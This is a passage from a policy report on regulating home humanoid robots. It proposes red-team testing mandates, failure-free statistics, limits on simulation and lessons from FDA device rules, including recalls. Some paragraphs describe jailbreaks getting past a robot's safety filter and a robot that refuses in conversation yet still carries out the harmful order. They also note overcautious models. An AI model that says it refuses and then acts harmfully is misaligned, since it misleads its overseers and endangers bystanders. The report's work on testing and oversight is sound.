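An outside company first studies who might attack the firm and how. The testers then spend at least 12 weeks attacking the live systems behind its critical services, and only a small group inside the firm knows about the test. Afterwards, the testers and the firm's defenders review the attacks together. The firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems. The authority then confirms that the test followed the rules, but not that the firm is secure.

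DORA shows that a law can make red-teaming compulsory without listing every attack in advance. Copying it exactly wouldn't work for robots, because banks test systems that are already in use, while a robot rule would also have to apply before the first sale. A test of whether a robot will scald a child also shouldn't involve a real child. Even tests without bystanders can be risky. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes an evaluation in which real-robot trials were halted after unsafe actions damaged hardware.

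### A draft rule for robots

A rule for home humanoids should require the maker to attack its own robot throughout development, when problems are easiest to fix. Before the first sale, an outside team should repeat the most serious tests. DORA lets many firms use their own staff for two out of every three tests. Robot makers could have similar freedom for later versions, but outsiders should do the first test because a new robot has no safety record.

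The outside team needs a robot with the same hardware and software that customers will get. Dorzhiev first tested a simplified version of the filter and found that 52.6% of the reworded attacks got through, when the correct figure was 10.2%. A similar mistake could just as easily make a dangerous robot look safe. Testers should also see the design documents and the model's internals, because they have only weeks to find flaws that real attackers may have years to find without that access.

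Twelve weeks of testing, as under DORA, would be a reasonable minimum for a home humanoid, while a small floor-cleaning robot would need much less. But a team could spend 12 weeks on easy tricks, so the rule should also require a set number of attempts for each type of harm. A hundred attempts per harm might be enough at first, with varied wording, rooms and lighting. Grover's trials cost about $2.60 each, so 100 attempts at each of 50 harms would cost $13,000 on a similar arm, excluding staff pay. Trials on a humanoid would cost far more, so testers could run most attempts in simulation and repeat the worst ones on the real robot, behind a barrier and with dummies in place of people.

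Testers should start from the risk file and try to cause every accident that the maker thinks could kill or permanently injure someone, including accidents that involve no attacker. The regulator should add some secret scenarios, in case the maker missed a hazard. It could take ideas from benchmarks such as IS-Bench, which has 161 household scenarios with 388 safety risks, according to *EMBGuard* (2026). It would have to develop more of the method itself, since *RedPhys* (2026) points out that some established benchmarks of physical understanding have no shared procedure for attacks.

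The rule should define failure by what the robot physically does. In the pan test, the robot fails if hot water lands within reach of the dummy, whether or not it refused first. It should also fail if it tries to pour the water but drops the pan in the sink, because the next version may succeed. Testers should record how often the robot refuses harmless requests, such as carrying a wooden spoon. Alt found signs that the safest models were overcautious, and owners may try to bypass the safeguards on a robot that refuses too much.

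Like the attack results in a risk file, detailed findings could help attackers, so the full report should go only to the maker, the regulator and, where relevant, the model's developer. Robey and colleagues shared a draft of their RoboPAIR work with the manufacturers before publishing it. But permanent secrecy would leave owners unable to protect themselves and would let a maker delay repairs. Owners should be told promptly if they need to disconnect a robot or install an update. The regulator should publish a summary once the maker has fixed the problem or after a set period, such as 90 days, whichever comes first.

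If testers find a repeatable way to make the robot kill or permanently injure someone, the maker should have to fix the problem before selling the robot. The testers should then try new variations, because the failures of Dorzhiev's filter show that blocking the exact words they used wouldn't be enough. Where possible, the repair should be outside the model, like the catch on the lid. For less serious harms, the rule could allow a low failure rate if the maker discloses it. A new model or a major software update should trigger the relevant tests again.

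A report with no failures is fairly weak evidence that a robot is safe, because the testers may have missed something. The evidence is stronger if they ran many varied trials. As under DORA, the certificate should therefore confirm only that the test followed the rules, not that the robot is safe. It should list what the testers tried, how many times and on which software version, so that a parent can check, for example, whether anyone tested the robot with a pan of hot water.

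## How much testing would show that a robot is safe?

A maker can usually test a robot enough before sale to show that it rarely spills a pan, but not enough to show that serious injuries are as rare as buyers would want. That would require running too many robots for too long.

### The failure-free rule

Suppose a robot causes serious injuries at a steady average rate of r per hour. The chance of no serious injury in one hour is 1 − r, and the chance of none in T hours is (1 − r)<sup>T</sup>. When r is small, this is almost exactly e<sup>−rT</sup>.

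To show that the true rate is below r, a maker needs a test that a robot with rate r would probably fail. If the maker accepts a 5% chance that such a robot passes by luck, it has to choose T so that e<sup>−rT</sup> = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so T is about 3/r. Statisticians call this 95% confidence. The chance that the robot is safe also depends on what engineers knew about it before the test, so 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% chance that it is safe.

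To show that a robot causes less than one serious injury per million hours, the maker needs about 3 million hours of testing without a serious injury. If someone is seriously injured during the test, the robot may still meet that standard, but showing it takes longer.

| Serious injuries during the test | Hours needed | Time for 1,000 robots running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 125 days |
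| 1 | 4.7 million | 198 days |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 262 days |

This target isn't especially strict. If 10,000 home robots each worked two hours a day, one serious injury per million hours would mean about seven a year. Showing a rate ten times lower would take the 1,000 test robots almost three and a half years.

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, which RAND published in 2016, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of non-stop driving at 25 miles an hour. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take about 11 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so showing that the cars matched the human rate for reported injuries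 would take only 3.9 million miles without an injury. The same 100 cars could drive that far in about two months.

Young (2020), in *Automated Driving System Safety*, disagrees and estimates that only millions of miles are needed to show safety for fatal crashes in the United States and China. Under the failure-free rule, a few million miles can't support a claim about deaths at the American rate, so Young's figure must depend on a different criterion or extra assumptions. Young's estimate for Sweden is 1.9 billion miles because fatal crashes are so rare there, and the failure-free rule also requires more miles when the benchmark is safer.

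The rule also assumes that the test resembles real use. Running 1,000 robots in copies of one kitchen would produce 3 million hours of evidence about that kitchen. Figure's trials covered 30 homes. Even if the company had picked them at random and found no dangerous layout, up to about 10% of homes could still have one.

### What 300 clean attempts show

The same arithmetic applies to a red team that counts attempts instead of hours. If testers make 300 random attempts and none succeeds, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed. With no successes in the 100 runs that Dorzhiev recommends, the limit would be about 3%.

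An accident rate of 1% is still high. A robot that carries a hot pan once a day and spills it 1% of the time would have three or four spills a year.

The bound is a poor measure of safety against attacks, because an attacker doesn't choose at random and needs only one success. If 20 out of 10,000 ways to word a request get the robot to pour boiling water over a child, a red team that tries 300 of them at random has a better than even chance of missing all 20. The maker could then truthfully report a rate "below 1%", even though an attacker could still trick the robot.

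### Can simulation supply the missing hours?

Developers can test a robot in simulation for hours without injuring anyone. The results count as evidence only if the robot would behave similarly in a real kitchen, and researchers have recently tested this by running the same control models in both settings.

In *PolaRiS* (2025), Jain, Zhang and colleagues turned short videos of real rooms into simulated rooms. The average correlation between simulated and real scores was 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Older simulated benchmarks predicted real performance poorly. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 for picking things up, using results from 752 real trials, but has less real data on opening and closing things. *X2Real* (2026) reports correlations of 0.96 for success at general manipulation tasks and 0.84 for total scores.

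These high correlations mean that a model which does better in simulation usually does better in reality, but the failure rates can still differ. In *GSWorld* (2025), two models succeeded in 50% and 55% of real attempts, but only 41% and 43.5% of simulated ones. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) found slightly higher scores in simulation than in reality, which is the more dangerous error for a safety claim. All of these studies measured whether robots did their jobs. A simulator could rank models perfectly on packing a bag and still be wrong about how boiling water spills from a pan.

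Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, worked out how much real testing a simulator can replace. They ran 60 tests on a real arm, repeated each one in simulation, and used the average difference to correct the results of hundreds of further simulations. This reduced the number of real tests needed by just over 25% when the correlation between paired tests was 0.72, and by just over 20% when it was 0.59. In a third experiment, the correlation was about −0.05 and simulation did not reduce the number of real tests needed. Adding more simulations eventually stopped helping, because the 60 real tests limited how precisely they could measure the simulator's error.

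Their experiments estimated average performance, and the same savings would probably be harder to achieve for rare injuries. Sixty real tests will almost never include an injury, so the maker would have no data for correcting the simulator's injury rate. Even a 25% saving would leave 2.25 million of the 3 million hours.

Simulation is more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used an AI video model to predict what a two-armed robot would see as it moved. The researchers added hazards to pictures of ordinary scenes, looked for unsafe behaviour in the generated videos, and reproduced examples of it on real robots. Reproducing a danger on a real robot confirms it even if the simulator is inaccurate, but a simulation that shows no danger is harder to interpret. The simulator underestimated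 the robot's success rates even on ordinary tasks, where each simulated attempt lasted only eight seconds.

A regulator that made one simulator compulsory would also encourage makers to tune their robots to it. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between a simulator and reality can make it hard to turn better simulated scores into better real performance.

### Staging the rare moment

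Most of those 3 million hours would be uneventful, so testers can save time by staging the dangerous moments. Suppose a child reaches for a hot pan once in every 1,000 hours of robot use. Testers could move a child-sized dummy towards the pan 3,000 times. If the dummy never gets burned, they can be 95% confident that fewer than one encounter in 1,000 would end in a burn. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one burn per million hours. At two minutes each, the 3,000 tests would take 100 hours.

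How much testing this saves depends on how often children reach for the pan. If they actually do so every 100 hours, the same tests support only a limit of one burn per 100,000 hours. The dummy also has to move like a child, and the calculation leaves out any danger the testers didn't think of. Similarly, Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that methods for exposing driverless cars to rare events more quickly typically need detailed data or a validated model of traffic.

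Scenario results also may not carry over to new places. HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Abridged Report* (2023) argues against approving a vehicle for an untested route in Milton Keynes after testing it only in Greenwich and Coventry. A regulator can't inspect every home, but it could limit approval to the tasks and types of home that the tests covered.

Testers can speed up the testing of some robot parts. A rig could open and close the catch on the pan's lid every ten seconds, which in a day would be more uses than a family would make in ten years. But *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, showed that this works only when a system handles few inputs in normal use and testers can supply them much faster. Aircraft flight controls take in new data at least ten times a second, and testing a single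 copy would take more than a million years to show that it meets aviation's targets. Figure's balance controller runs 1,000 times a second, so it is much more like the flight controls than the catch.

### Proving a small part safe

A mathematical proof can cover every possible input to a program, including untested ones. Engineers can't currently write such a proof for everything a VLA might do in a kitchen, but they might be able to write one for a small, separate program that limits the robot's speed. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing a learned system with a conventional one that engineers can verify rigorously, as long as the conventional system is enough to prevent accidents.

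A safety proof assumes that the sensors and motors work and that the engineers proved the right property. A proof that the robot's hand opens only when something supports the pan would still allow the robot to release the pan into a toddler's hands. Speed limits and fixed barriers are easier to specify, so proof suits a bolted-down laundry arm better than a humanoid that has to keep its balance to stop safely.

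### Releasing a few robots first

A maker could also sell a small number of robots, watch them closely, and sell more if nobody gets hurt. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) makes a similar argument about aircraft. It argues that a new type at first needs only enough evidence to justify flying a few aircraft for six months or so. If those flights are safe, they help to justify the next six months with a larger fleet.

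*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) calculates how fast such a fleet can grow. It starts from the engineers' confidence, before release, that the design contains no fault that could cause an accident. If that confidence is 92%, a period without accidents justifies 95% confidence that the fleet will complete five times as much further operation without one.

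For example, 100 robots used for six months provide 50 robot-years of experience. If they cause no accidents, the maker can plan for another 250 robot-years, or 500 robots for six months. If those cause no accidents either, the next stage can have 3,000 robots.

The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, so the evidence collected before release still matters. Starting from 50% confidence, the 50 robot-years would justify only ten more, which isn't enough to keep the original 100 robots running for another six months. Nobody could credibly be 92% sure that a VLA-controlled humanoid has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues think such confidence is plausible for simple machines in controlled places, such as a self-driving truck in a mine. A home humanoid is more like a car on public roads, for which they suggest starting from confidence in a very low accident rate. That supports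 predictions for only a short early period.

The talk *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022) concludes that phased deployment of driverless cars won't work as its supporters hope. Phased deployment exposes customers to a robot that might be dangerous. Suppose a robot seriously injures someone every 10,000 hours, and each robot works two hours a day. Over six months, 100 robots would seriously injure about four people, and 10,000 robots about 360. Starting with the smaller group greatly reduces total injuries, but each family in that group faces the same risk as in a full launch. The maker should tell those families that they are part of a test.

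### How an update undoes the evidence

All of these calculations assume that the robot stays the same. Retraining a VLA can change how the robot moves in situations unrelated to the reason for the update. A maker that released a new model every three months would never finish the 125-day test.

Old evidence is still useful if the new version is probably no worse. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to keep some of it. In the paper's example, a driverless car tested in winter will now drive in summer, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. The car's 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios then count as about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Tests done before a robot was retrained may count for less, since it's harder to compare the behaviour of two neural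 networks than the weather in two seasons.

A repair after an accident raises the same problem, because the maker will want to leave the accident out and restart the count of hours. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites earlier work showing that it is more cautious to keep counting the failure and assume that the repair changed nothing. If the injury happened after 500,000 hours, the maker would then need about 4.2 million more hours without another injury, compared with 3 million if it restarted the count.

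Evidence about a separate safety layer lasts longer. If updates can't alter the speed limiter, for example, the proof that it works stays valid. But a new model might trigger the limiter more often, or injure people at speeds the limiter allows, so the maker still has to test the whole robot.

### What to ask for before and after sale

Before a robot goes on sale, a regulator can reasonably ask for direct evidence about common failures. Ten robots that each carry 30 pans a day could complete 3,000 trips in ten days. If they spill nothing, the maker has shown a spill rate below one in 1,000. The regulator can also ask for staged encounters with dummies, proof or thorough testing of the safety layer, and real-world trials to measure the simulator's errors. The maker should state how many robots it will release first and what would make it stop the release.

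Requiring 3 million hours before the first sale would be much harder to justify. At $20,000 each, the price of 1X's NEO, the 1,000 robots alone would cost $20 million. Small companies couldn't afford that, and people who can't safely carry their own pans would wait longer for help.

After sale, the evidence builds up quickly. A fleet of 10,000 robots working two hours a day would reach 3 million hours in five months. The regulator needs reports of both hours and injuries to calculate an injury rate. It also needs logs that separate missed dangers from false alarms. Salako and Muhammad show that failure counts that combine the two can make software look safer than it is, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. Kalra and Paddock recommend rules with scheduled safety reviews, so that requirements can change as evidence comes in.

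Evidence about deaths would take far longer to collect. To show a rate below one death per 100 million hours, the same 10,000 robots would have to work for 41 years with no deaths and no software changes.

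## What does the regulation of medical devices show?

Medical-device law comes closest to requiring all three measures. Before selling a surgical robot in the United States, a maker must analyse its risks, run a quality system that inspectors can examine, and submit evidence that the robot is secure against attackers. Studies of recalls and injuries reveal weaknesses in this system, but they can't show how many injuries it prevents.

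### One surgical robot's way to market

The da Vinci 5 is a surgical robot from the Californian company Intuitive. A surgeon sits at a console and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms copy those movements with small instruments inside the patient. Unlike a VLA-controlled robot, the da Vinci 5 doesn't choose what to do next.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices Undergoing US Food and Drug Administration* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) gives tongue depressors as an example of class I, powered wheelchairs of class II and implantable pacemakers of class III. A letter from the FDA (2025) to Intuitive puts the da Vinci 5 in class II. Makers can usually sell class I devices without a review. The rest have three main routes to market.

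| Route | When a maker uses it | What the maker has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | The new device is "substantially equivalent" to the older one |
| De Novo | Nothing similar exists, but the risk is low or moderate | The device is safe and effective, on its own evidence |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The risk is high | The device is safe and effective, normally with a clinical trial |

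Intuitive had sold earlier da Vinci models for years, so it could use the 510(k) route. It applied in August 2023 and got clearance 199 days later, according to *FDA 510(k) Premarket Notification*, a copy of the agency's record. Brusco (2024) reported that the clearance covered the same procedures as the previous model, except heart operations and operations on children. To add certain heart procedures, Intuitive needed another clearance, which it announced in *Da Vinci 5 Cleared for Cardiac Procedures* (2026). It even filed a new 510(k) to add a gauge to the surgeon's screen that shows how hard the instruments press, according to a summary published by Innolitics. Under similar rules, a home humanoid cleared to fold towels would need a new clearance to carry hot pans.

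Johnson & Johnson took the De Novo route for Ottava, a robot built into the operating table. The FDA authorised it in July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization* (2026). The authorisation covers operations such as gastric bypass and appendix removal, and the company is running a separate trial for groin hernias. Competitors can now cite Ottava as the older device in their own 510(k) applications.

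The FDA is still working out how to judge robots that do more by themselves. It issued draft guidance on surgical robots in September 2026 and planned a two-day workshop on systems with autonomous or remote capabilities (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*).

The 510(k) route is cheap because it reuses evidence from older devices, but it can also pass on their faults. A maker may cite a device that is under a class I recall, the most serious kind, according to *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023). The study found that devices authorized this way had 6.4 times the risk of a class I recall themselves, MedTech Dive reported. The difference may partly arise because some types of device are harder to make safely, but inherited design faults are a plausible cause.

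Similarity would be even weaker evidence of safety for humanoids. Two robots could have identical arms, motors and weight, yet one might hand a child a hot pan because its maker trained the model on different recordings. A regulator that compared only hardware specifications would miss the difference.

### A risk file that stays open

Most device makers write their risk files using ISO 14971, under which they estimate first how often a dangerous situation will arise and then how often that situation will hurt someone. A single probability score can hide the difference between the two.

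Injury reports can supply rough answers. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016), in *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, analysed reports to the FDA about surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when American surgeons performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. In 1,557 cases, or about 89 per 100,000 operations, a burnt or broken piece of an instrument fell into the patient. An injury or death followed in 120 of those cases (8%), or about seven per 100,000 operations. An engineer could reduce the first rate by making instruments stronger and the second by making the pieces show up clearly on an X-ray.

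ISO 14971 also requires the maker to judge all the remaining risks together. This would have changed the hazard table for Mia's kitchen, where every row passed on its own. Three of those rows each allowed about ten burns a year across 10,000 robots, or about 30 in total.

The maker then weighs the overall risk against the medical benefit. A cancer patient may reasonably accept a small risk of injury from a robot that removes a tumour. It is harder to say how many burns a year would be acceptable from a robot that carries hot pans, and the answer might differ for a parent in a hurry and a disabled person who can't lift a pan. A robot law would have to set that limit or specify who sets it.

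ISO 14971 requires the maker to keep collecting information after sale and to reopen the file when the estimates turn out to be wrong. The Machinery Regulation's risk assessment concentrates on what the maker can foresee when it sells the machine, so robot regulators have more reason to copy this requirement than any other part of the standard.

### What inspectors can read

A new FDA rule on quality systems took effect on 2 February 2026. It adopts ISO 13485, an international standard for how device makers design, manufacture and monitor their products. The standard builds risk management into each stage. The FDA considers the new requirements substantially similar to the old ones overall.

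FDA inspectors can now demand a company's internal audit reports, which they generally could not do under the old rule. Suppose an internal auditor at a robot company wrote that engineers had stopped repeating the person-detection tests after each update. An inspector could ask for that report and check what the managers did about it. Companies might respond by writing vaguer reports, so inspectors also need to look at the test records.

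The FDA's new inspection manual has a section on cybersecurity, according to the consultancy Exponent (2026). The section lets inspectors check whether a company still follows the security procedures it described in its application.

In these inspections, inspectors can trace how a company handled a single failure. An inspector might pick a complaint that an instrument moved by itself, and ask to see the investigation, the risk estimate and any design change that followed. This would work for robots even if nobody could explain the VLA's decision, because the inspector would be checking the company's response to the failure.

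### The nearest thing to a red-teaming mandate

Section 524B of the Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act is the closest American precedent for required adversarial testing of a physical product. Congress passed it in December 2022, and it has applied to submissions since 29 March 2023. It covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The FDA counts a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, so almost any humanoid robot would meet this definition if it were a medical device.

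The U.S. Code section *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* requires device makers to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, and a list of the device's software components. They must also have processes that provide "reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are cybersecure", and supply security updates. The legal database Counsel Stack shows no amendment since 2022.

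In its guidance *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA asks makers for penetration testing, the kind of simulated attack that DORA requires for some financial firms. The law itself doesn't mention such testing. The agency asks makers to submit a report covering the testers' expertise and independence, and the scope, length, methods and findings of the tests. If an outside company did the testing, the maker should send that company's original report. The maker should also explain any decision to leave a weakness unfixed, and should repeat security testing after sale at intervals that match the risk, such as once a year.

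For a surgical robot, testers might look for a default password or a route from the hospital's network to the robot's controls. Under the guidance, the maker should also explain how it would stop an attack that could harm many patients at once. Such testing could have caught a flaw like UniPwn, which let attackers use the same key on many Unitree robots.

The guidance isn't binding, and a maker can satisfy the law in another way. But the FDA decides whether the device goes on sale, so a maker has a strong reason to follow its advice. In one example, the agency says it would probably reject a hospital alarm system if its maker couldn't show adequate protection against a newly discovered threat. The security firm Blue Goat Cyber, which has an interest in the matter, says that reviewers treat the guidance as the practical standard and that, by mid-2026, the FDA had not used its power under section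 524B to add binding requirements. Even after a device is on sale, the government can use an anti-fraud law, the False Claims Act, against companies with poor cybersecurity, as the law firm Morgan Lewis explains in *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025).

This arrangement would suit robots in some ways. Congress set a general duty, and the FDA can update the recommended tests as attacks change. Testers can work for the maker but must disclose how independent they are from the developers.

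Like the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the FDA's guidance deals mainly with intruders, which is its biggest weakness as a model for robot rules. The FDA could still raise jailbreaks as an ordinary safety problem, but the guidance doesn't set out a red-team test for them. It also lists "a change to an algorithm" among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity if the software's structure and connections stay the same. Retraining a VLA fits that description but could make the robot vulnerable to a jailbreak that the previous version resisted, so a robot law shouldn't copy this exemption.

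### Approving changes in advance

The same 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker of an AI device describes specific future changes, how it will test them, and what risks they could create. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new application, as long as they pass the agreed tests and the device keeps its intended use.

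For example, the maker of software that finds broken bones in X-rays could plan to retrain it every six months on images from new hospitals. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum accuracy. If the new version missed more fractures than the plan allowed, the maker couldn't release it under the plan.

The FDA first cleared the da Vinci 5 without authorising such a plan, and its record for a further clearance in January 2026 also states that it had authorised none.

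The maker of a home humanoid could use such a plan to improve how the robot does a job it already has. Suppose the maker retrains the VLA every month so that the robot grips pans more firmly. The plan could require 3,000 trips without a spill, staged encounters with a child-sized dummy, and no change to the separate speed limiter.

Because retraining can change how the robot does its other chores, the maker would need to retest those too. If each of 100 chores needed ten robots for ten days, testing them all in those ten days would take 1,000 robots. Simulation would reduce that number only if it predicted injuries well.

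New tasks are even harder to plan for. If an update teaches the robot to bathe an elderly resident, the original plan won't include tests for water temperature or for holding a wet person safely. The FDA's system would treat this as a new use. A maker might try to avoid the problem by writing a plan for "general household assistance", but nobody could say in advance which tests that plan should include.

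Regulators could approve physical limits instead of a list of chores. The robot could learn any task that it can do at low speed, without lifting people, and with objects under two kilograms and below 45°C. Conventional controls outside the VLA would enforce as many of these limits as possible. A new way of folding towels would fall within the plan, but bathing a resident would not. However, a light, cool kitchen knife would also fall within it, so the limits would need to exclude dangerous objects. The safety argument would then depend on the learned model again, because the robot would need it to recognise those objects.

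Robots that learn from their owners would make this harder, because each home could end up with a different version of the software. The FDA allows plans for devices that adapt to a particular site. A humanoid's maker would need to test each version automatically before the robot used its new skill, and nobody has shown that such tests can reliably catch rare dangers.

### Notified bodies and the PIP implants

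The EU relies on notified bodies for medical devices, as it does for some machinery, but it sets stricter rules for their audits. For any device above the lowest risk class, a notified body assesses the maker's quality system and reviews technical documents. Under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, it must then audit the maker at least once a year. It must also visit unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices or production. A certificate lasts up to five years.

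Lawmakers added the compulsory unannounced visits after a scandal at the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which had filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the gel it had declared. Roughly 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants, some of which ruptured. PIP's notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, so staff could hide the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusually high number of ruptures.

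TÜV Rheinland didn't inspect the company's business records or order tests of the implants during those ten years. An auditor who compared purchases of the approved gel with the number of implants sold might have noticed that PIP was buying far too little of it. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the old law required notified bodies to make such checks only if they had evidence that a device might not comply.

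A robot company could cheat in a similar way by submitting carefully tested software and shipping a different version. An unannounced auditor could take a robot from the warehouse, or buy one from a shop, and compare its software with the tested copy. The check takes an afternoon and doesn't require the auditor to understand the model.

A shortage of assessors then slowed the 2017 reform. Notified bodies had to qualify again under the stricter rules, and makers had to replace the certificates for thousands of devices already on sale. By October 2022, makers had submitted 8,120 applications and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. The EU feared that hospitals would lose access to devices they needed, so in 2023 it moved the main deadline from May 2024 to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for others. The old certificates stayed in use years longer than lawmakers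 had intended.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision to reduce the burden. It would remove the fixed five-year limit on certificates, allow less frequent audits, and permit unannounced visits only for a specific reason. It would also introduce change plans similar to the American ones. The 2017 rules continue to apply until both the European Parliament and the Council adopt the proposal.

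Fewer routine audits would free assessors to work on new devices. But restricting unannounced visits looks like a mistake. Random visits are most useful when the auditor doesn't know that anything is wrong, and TÜV Rheinland had no obvious reason to suspect PIP until late in the fraud. For robots, the better lesson from the shortage is to train assessors before a mandate starts, and to apply the mandate to the most dangerous machines first.

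### What recalls and injuries reveal

If stricter checks before sale prevent harm, devices that went through them would probably have fewer serious recalls. *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process* (Zuckerman et al., 2011) tested this by examining 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA thought could involve serious health problems or death. Of the recalled devices, 71% had come through the 510(k) route, 19% had come through the stricter premarket approval route, and 7% had been exempt from review. The study concluded that the approval process needed reform.

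However, far more devices use the 510(k) route than premarket approval, so 510(k) devices would account for most recalls even if they were just as safe. Dubin and colleagues corrected for this by comparing recall rates among 28,556 devices that reached the market between 2008 and 2017, of which only 310 had premarket approval. Makers recalled 27% of the devices with premarket approval and 11% of the 510(k) devices. For class I recalls, the figures were 5.2% and 0.8%. After accounting for time on the market, devices with premarket approval had 7.3 times the class I recall rate of 510(k) devices.

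Premarket approval is for products like pacemakers, where a small fault can kill, and the FDA watches them more closely after sale. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the approval route from the risk of the device, and it doesn't show that clinical trials make devices more dangerous. A better criticism of the 510(k) route is that 13 of the 80 recalled 510(k) devices in the Zuckerman study were in the highest risk class, according to the review article *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*. Their makers had avoided the stricter review meant for that class.

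Alemzadeh and colleagues looked at harm more directly and found 10,624 reports about surgical robots, which covered 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The reported rate of injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007. In 1,078 cases, instruments behaved in unintended ways, such as moving without a command or failing to work. The people who filed the reports linked 52 injuries and two deaths to these events.

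Those figures don't measure how many people the robots harmed. In a closer review of 86 deaths, half the reports attributed the death to the ordinary risks of surgery, and almost a third gave no usable cause. Many problems went unreported. Hospitals' own studies found malfunctions in about 3% of operations, roughly six times the rate in the FDA's data. Reports rose sharply in 2013, partly because Intuitive had changed its reporting practices and the press had begun to cover the robots' safety. The data are more than a decade old, although a 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls them the most comprehensive available.

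Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 60 of 950 AI-enabled devices, in 182 recall events. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical testing had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

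Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used a different method to study 903 devices, 43 of which their makers had recalled. Their evidence about testing was weaker. Devices whose records had no information on clinical studies had 1.4 times the recall rate of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.8 to 3.5, so there may be no difference. The evidence about hardware was clearer. Devices combining software with hardware had about 4.5 times the recall rate of software alone (plausible range 1.9 to 10.7), though hardware can break or overheat, so the difference may have nothing to do with AI. Most of the devices analysed medical images, and neither study shows how often a robot that makes its own decisions would fail.

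None of these studies has an unregulated comparison group, so nobody knows how many patients the same robots would have injured without FDA review. The recall data also omit dangerous designs that the FDA rejected or that their makers abandoned after writing the risk file. Recall counts are hard to interpret because they depend both on how many devices have faults and on whether somebody finds them, so a country with no inspectors might have very few recalls even if many of its devices were faulty.

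Section 524B could provide better evidence because it applied only to submissions made from 29 March 2023. Researchers could compare similar devices submitted shortly before and after that date by counting the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders later found in each group. A government introducing robot rules could make such a comparison easier by phasing the rules in by type of robot and collecting injury data before the first deadline.

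### What depends on a narrow use

Much of this system would work for a general-purpose robot. A maker can keep its risk file up to date no matter what chores the robot does, and an auditor can arrive unannounced at any factory. Testers can also attack any robot before it is sold, though the rules would need to cover spoken and visual tricks as well as network intrusions.

Incident reporting would have to change for home robots. Makers and distributors submitted about 98% of the reports in the Alemzadeh study, and they depend on hospitals to tell them about problems. A parent whose robot nearly drops a pan probably won't report it, so the robot would have to record near misses itself, with privacy limits on what it sends to the maker.

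Clearance by similarity, clinical trials and advance approval of changes all rely on a well-defined use. A trial can measure complications from gallbladder surgery because everyone agrees what the operation involves and which patients need it. "Helping around the house" is too vague for an equivalent trial. Regulators could approve one group of chores at a time, but much of the appeal of a humanoid is that its owner can ask it to do new tasks.

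The da Vinci 5 also has a surgeon at the controls and a team beside the patient. In 780 of the reports that Alemzadeh and colleagues studied, the team switched to an operation without the robot. A parent in the next room can't take over in the same way from a home robot handling a pan of boiling water.

American surgeons may also use a cleared device for a procedure the FDA hasn't reviewed, and regulation relies on their training to judge when that is reasonable. Parents would likewise use a robot cleared only for towels on other chores, but they lack comparable training. Enforcing a narrow use at home would require the robot to recognise and refuse unapproved chores, and the tests on Grover's arm showed that a model can refuse an order in conversation and still carry it out.

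## What does the regulation of vehicles show?

Vehicle regulators used to judge a car almost entirely by testing it. For automated driving, they increasingly audit the manufacturer as well, because no fixed set of tests can cover every situation a car might face on the road. United Nations rules agreed in June 2026 combine an audit, a safety case, tests and reporting after sale, but they aren't yet in force. The best crash data come from one American fleet that entered service under different rules in different states.

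### Two ways to let a car onto the market

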